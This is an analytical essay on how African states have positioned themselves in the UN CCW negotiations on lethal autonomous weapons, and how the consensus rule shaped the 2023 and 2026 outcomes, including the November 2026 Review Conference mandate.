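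They were ready to negotiate something less definite than what West African states had asked for in 2024. The working paper supports a two-tier approach, with prohibitions on some weapons and restrictions on others, but it calls the result "an instrument" and never describes it as legally binding. That wording presumably made it easier for some states to sign. It also makes an African state's signature on the paper weaker evidence of support for a treaty than the Freetown Communiqué is.

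None of the five African states that had asked for a ban by 2018 signed either version, nor did South Africa, which had spoken for the African Group that year. Some may have become less keen on new law, while others may have wanted more than the rolling text offered or never received instructions. Because states may have had opposite reasons for not signing, counting signatures is a poor way to tell which African governments want the strictest rules.

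The largest change came in March 2026. During that month's GGE session, the number of states supporting negotiations on the rolling text rose from more than 40 to more than 70 within a week, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. She reports that the new supporters included "a group of African states" but does not name them or say who spoke for them. The increase was too small to include every African state that had not yet supported negotiations. It could have included all those that were parties to the CCW or had signed it (26 by Bhila's count), or only a few of them.

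Even so, the episode counts against Bhila's low opinion of regional solidarity. In 2020 the talks needed detailed proposals, and a group that could only pledge support had little to offer. By 2026 the GGE had a text, and the text's supporters wanted as many governments as possible to say they would negotiate on it. They therefore needed pledges from African states, whether from the whole African Group or only some of its members.

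### Military benefits and regional rules

Some Africans see uses for these weapons as well as dangers. Oyewole, Isike and colleagues (2025) argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Africa* that autonomous systems could give African forces better surveillance and more precise strikes, with fewer military casualties and at lower cost. They recommend that governments weigh these benefits against the risks to human rights, democracy, sovereignty and regional stability, but acknowledge that many African states oppose developing such weapons. ISS Africa also mentions a potential benefit.

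Oyewole and colleagues report that about 19 African countries acquired drones with some degree of autonomy over the past two decades. This is good evidence of interest in drones but much weaker evidence of interest in autonomous weapons, because a drone can fly itself while a person decides on every attack. Their broad definition includes unarmed machines for delivering supplies or evacuating soldiers. A government could buy all of these and still support a strict treaty on weapons that choose their own targets.

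They also give a reason for caution unrelated to foreign powers. On 12 October 2007, a computerised anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned during a South African army exercise at Lohatla and fired uncontrollably, killing nine of the army's own soldiers and injuring 14. The cause may have been mechanical or a software error, and the gun was automated rather than run by AI. Still, an African government that hopes to save its troops' lives with autonomous weapons would have to consider the risk that the weapons could kill them.

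Insecurity at home seems to make some governments more supportive of a strict treaty and others less. VCDNP's *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls*, a Vienna disarmament centre's summary of an article by Alexander Hoppenbrouwers, reports that small states of the Global South tend to want a strict treaty, while middle-sized states with armed violence at home or nearby are generally less supportive. But West African representatives in Freetown saw terrorism and armed conflict as reasons to support one, and Nigeria, which has fought a jihadist insurgency for well over a decade, joined the G15.

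Nigeria is also one of the three African states that Bhila thinks may be moving towards developing autonomous weapons. This need not be a contradiction, because a two-tier treaty would let a government keep some systems for its own defence while banning those it most fears others having. This may be partly why such a treaty attracts more African support than a total ban. African states would then disagree again when they had to decide which weapons to prohibit.

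In *Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Olumba, Oyewole and colleagues (2025) find existing regional and international safeguards insufficient and hope to lay the groundwork for African-led regulation, based partly on ubuntu. In this African ethical tradition, people are persons through their relations with others. On this view, responsibility for a weapon is collective, and people must keep meaningful control over its design and use. The same four scholars wrote the article on military benefits, so they do not see regulation and military use as mutually exclusive.

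Like the G15's, their argument bases human control on more than IHL, but it draws its ethics from African thought. It would still have to be turned into rules that a defence ministry could follow, such as who must approve an attack and who answers for a mistake. African governments could agree on such rules without the consent of Russia or the United States and use them to restrict what their own forces buy or what foreign armies test on their territory. The rules would not bind foreign armies elsewhere, or the companies that sell to armed groups.

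## How African positions fare under the consensus rule

Bhila thinks the consensus rule gives small states an advantage, because expertise counts for more in the CCW than in forums where states vote.

The drawback of the consensus rule is that the military powers can use their veto with little political damage. Bhila adds that blocking gives them time to make up their minds while no new rules apply, which is probably the more important point. A veto can only keep things as they are, which suits a state that is building autonomous weapons and wants no new rules. A state that wants a treaty gains nothing by blocking a weak text, because that would leave it with no text at all.

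### The bias language of May 2023

Bhila's main example is a few words about algorithmic bias in the GGE's report of May 2023. A targeting system that uses AI learns to recognise people from examples, so if the examples mostly show one group, it will make more mistakes about others. Bhila cites a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Training examples may also reflect the prejudices of the society that produced them.

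A program that works well where its makers tested it can also fail elsewhere. Bhila imagines a weapon that misidentifies young men in an African community as fighters when they are wrestling and shouting insults for fun. A soldier could make the same mistake, but every copy of a program would make it, and Bhila points out that a discriminatory algorithm can take years to correct. He limits this argument to weapons that target people, and it hardly applies to those that look for tanks.

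Bhila and Ingvild Bode also wrote a post about bias in military decision support systems, which appears on the ICRC's *Ishmael Bhila* page. These systems advise people rather than fire on their own, so a person at least has a chance to catch a mistake.

On 17 May 2023 the GGE discussed a draft that mentioned "unintended bias" and automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. The Philippines asked for a clearer reference to racial and gender bias. Canada wanted the text to name ethnicity, gender, age and disability. Costa Rica, Panama and Mexico supported them, and Mexico wanted measures to prevent bias, not just mitigate it.

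The next day's draft left out race. Bhila probably meant this version when he told RSIL that the "first draft" listed ethnicity and gender but covered race only with an "inter alia". The final report named no groups. It encouraged measures to reduce automation bias in operators and "unintended bias" in a weapon's AI capabilities.

Bhila told RSIL that the final draft, written "way after working hours", had removed the concerns altogether. That slightly overstates the change, because the general wording about bias survived. But the report no longer indicated who the bias was likely to harm, and Mexico's demand for prevention had failed. A developer could say it had reduced unintended bias without testing the system separately on people of different races or ages.

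The example is limited evidence about Africa, because none of the five states that Bhila names as asking for stronger language was African. By his count, only five African states attended that week, and only Algeria and South Africa spoke, both very briefly and neither on 17 May. But Nigeria and Sierra Leone had co-sponsored the G15's draft protocol, which would have required states to ensure that weapons did not rely on data that could perpetuate gender or racial bias.

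Bhila also doesn't identify who objected to the stronger wording. He notes that the United States, Britain, Russia and Australia leave racial and gender bias out of almost all their papers, and concludes that militarised states controlled the outcome. Canada, a NATO member, complicates that conclusion. Under consensus, though, no state has to object aloud, because the chair can drop any wording he expects a party to refuse.

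Bhila quotes Thompson Chengeta's account of a similar incident in 2019. No state contested a paragraph on racial and gender discrimination during the discussion, but it was missing from the version that delegates received that evening. South Africa and Canada asked why, but the paragraph stayed out.

### Late sessions

Bhila also told RSIL that militarised states often make sure the talks run into the night. Their delegations can change shifts, while a lone diplomat from a small state eventually has to leave the room. He offered no evidence beyond saying "my research showed". He gave the interview about a month after the May session, when he was at most two months into eight months of interviews with diplomats. *Strained missions*, which he published the following year, describes overstretched delegations at length but does not repeat the accusation.

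Bhila is probably right that late sessions hurt small delegations, but that doesn't show that anyone plans them for this purpose. Talks that need everyone's agreement tend to run late anyway, because delegations save their concessions for the deadline. In September 2026, the chair arranged the evening meetings. With a day and a half left, he sent the paragraphs on the human role to an informal meeting that night, according to the United Nations transcript. He said many delegations regarded those paragraphs as a package, and he thought an informal setting would suit them better. To show intent, Bhila would have to find out who asked for the extra hours and whether small delegations had left by the time the wording changed.

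### The G15's influence

Bhila credits the G15 with changing how the military powers behave. He writes that after the group submitted its draft protocol, these powers began to present their own ideas as "draft articles", in the form of law, instead of the looser papers they had sent before. He also writes that the GGE's reports gave more room to ethics. His evidence for both changes is one interview, on 25 September 2023, with a diplomat who called the draft articles "the American way of extending their hand" and found "a more ethical flavour" in the reports.

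The account of a diplomat who attended the talks deserves weight, but there are other explanations. A government that wants no new rules has good reason to write draft articles that restate existing law before another draft becomes the basis for negotiation. Alexander Hoppenbrouwers, in the article that VCDNP summarised, dates the draft protocol to 11 May 2023, so the protocol can't have prompted any draft articles written before then unless an earlier version was already circulating.

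The G15 was not the only group to raise ethics. The Non-Aligned Movement, which Bhila thinks has little to contribute on security, referred to morality and ethics in a paper it submitted in 2022. Concern about bias had also spread beyond the Global South by March 2024, when six countries of the Global North and four of the Global South submitted a joint paper on it.

### The GGE's report of September 2026

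Algeria spoke for the African states that are parties to the CCW at the GGE's last session under its three-year mandate, which opened on 31 August 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, the African Group considered the June version of the rolling text good enough to negotiate on and wanted the Review Conference to adopt a mandate to do so. It asked other states not to weaken the text, and especially to keep its combination of prohibitions and restrictions. It also wanted human judgment to precede and inform the control of these weapons, but it did not want the rules to stop states from lawfully developing, buying and using technology for their legitimate defence.

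This was much more specific than the pledges of solidarity that Bhila associates with regional groups. It was also more cautious than the African Group's 2021 position, since the Group now asked for "an instrument" without saying it had to be legally binding.

Cameroon, Lesotho, Mozambique and Sierra Leone also joined a statement that Brazil read out for 39 parties, and Nigeria supported it as an observer. South Africa proposed changing the definition of an autonomous weapon to require that it can "positively identify" its targets, hoping to make identification more certain and accountability easier. But the definition might then exclude weapons too crude to identify anyone reliably, which are the ones that most need rules.

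On Thursday 3 September the chair removed one paragraph. He explained that some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal. The GGE adopted the report by consensus the next day, after further cuts to the text.

The following week, at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Brazil said the rolling text no longer required the weapons to be reliable and predictable or their use to be traceable, as every earlier version had. The language on prohibitions was also weaker. Panama and Cuba regretted the loss of ethical considerations, so whatever attention to ethics the reports had gained by 2023 did not last. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental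 changes at the last minute.

Proposals to address bias fared no better than they had three years earlier. Armenia had welcomed the safeguards on reliability and bias in Thursday's draft, but after the adoption Mexico again regretted the lack of firmer provisions on preventing bias.

Still, consensus secured the agreement of the United States, which a vote could not have done. The United States accepted a common description of autonomous weapons, which it said had "long eluded us", and agreed that control and human judgment are necessary for complying with the law. It is less clear how deep this agreement goes. Colombia mentioned that the chair had made interpretive declarations about the description on the day of the adoption. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2026 post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

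Russia told the preparatory meeting that it still considered existing law sufficient. In its view, autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and each state should decide for itself how people control them. It wanted the GGE to remain "a forum for discussions".

The United States did not rule out an instrument, but said the group needed more time to work out how existing law applies. It suggested a mandate of several years, with more sessions each year and subgroups on legal or technical issues. More expert work is reasonable for a technology that changes this quickly. But a mission with one disarmament diplomat cannot follow several subgroups, so the American plan would probably put small states at a greater disadvantage, whatever its purpose.

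### The Review Conference of November 2026

In October 2026 a General Assembly committee called on the CCW's parties to negotiate rules. The vote was 163 to five, with nine abstentions, according to allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an analysis by Rahel Hassen of the Institute for Security Studies. Egypt, Nigeria and Sierra Leone co-sponsored the resolution, and most African states voted for it, though Burundi and the Republic of Congo abstained. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

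The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General urged delegates in a video message to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published its own count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 were parties to the CCW, they made up just over three quarters of its 128 members.

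Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the consensus rule affected that majority. The main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its key parts were in square brackets, which mark wording that delegations have not agreed on. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and then a protocol again. The next version was an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and a later version dropped that presumption.

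At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases had been removed, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The head of Russia's delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Some delegates suspected this was a tactic. Either way, it is better evidence for Bhila's point about blocking than anything in his interviews. A small state's diplomat who has no instructions usually has to keep quiet, but when Russia's diplomat had none, the majority rewrote the text. Supporters of a treaty could have vetoed the last version, but the GGE's mandate was about to run out and they would have had nothing to replace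 it.

The African Group therefore got only part of what it asked for. It had wanted a mandate to negotiate and a text that combined prohibitions with restrictions. Løvold's account of the final night does not mention any African delegation, so it is hard to know whether African delegations resisted the concessions or helped make them.

The change of verb may matter less than the reaction to it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty. Dropping "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" is more serious, because states can now spend their time arguing about whether they are writing law at all. They have two years to draft the text, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). A Swiss ambassador had chaired the conference,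 and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward" in a press release that appears in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

### The choice of forum

Campaigners drew the opposite conclusion. Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) is subtitled "We must take the issue elsewhere", and Løvold agrees. The obvious alternative is the General Assembly, where Russia and the United States have no veto. Hoppenbrouwers argued for this move in 2024, adding that the Global South is better represented there. Every African state is a member, including the 28 that Bhila counts as outside the CCW. Chengeta has argued that the CCW is the wrong forum, and Bhila thinks it falls short on inclusion and equality.

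The October vote suggests that a majority would not be hard to find. But the resolution asked the CCW's parties to negotiate, and some governments that voted for it may not want a rival process. In its earlier resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly welcomed the GGE's "ongoing and valuable work."

Singapore told the United Nations preparatory meeting that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states most capable of developing and operating these weapons, which is the main reason for keeping the talks in Geneva. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but also warned against taking the talks out of the CCW, because splitting them between forums could deepen divisions. An African campaign to move the talks to the General Assembly would have to start by winning over South Africa, one of the continent's most active delegations.

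A CCW protocol binds only the states that choose to join it, which weakens Singapore's objection. Russia could help write a protocol and then not join it. In practice, states may have to choose between a strict treaty that the military powers won't join and a weak one that they might.

A strict treaty could still be worth having for Africa. Like regional rules, it could limit what governments buy and what foreign forces do on their territory. But it would do nothing about a foreign power that sends such weapons to one side in a civil war. Hassen reports a UN finding that drones killed more than 1,630 civilians in Sudan between January and October 2026. She says such cases do not establish that the targeting was autonomous, but a treaty that only peaceful states joined would not help in a war like Sudan's.

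Bhila objects to voting because states vote on texts they did not shape. That is true of many resolutions but less true of a treaty conference, where delegations can argue over the wording for weeks before anyone votes. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus, and the General Assembly adopted it by vote a few days later.

African states could try the same with autonomous weapons. They could use the next two years in Geneva to shape the text, and take it to New York if Russia or the United States blocks it. Many of them lack the staff to follow the subject in even one city, and they would then have to follow it in both.
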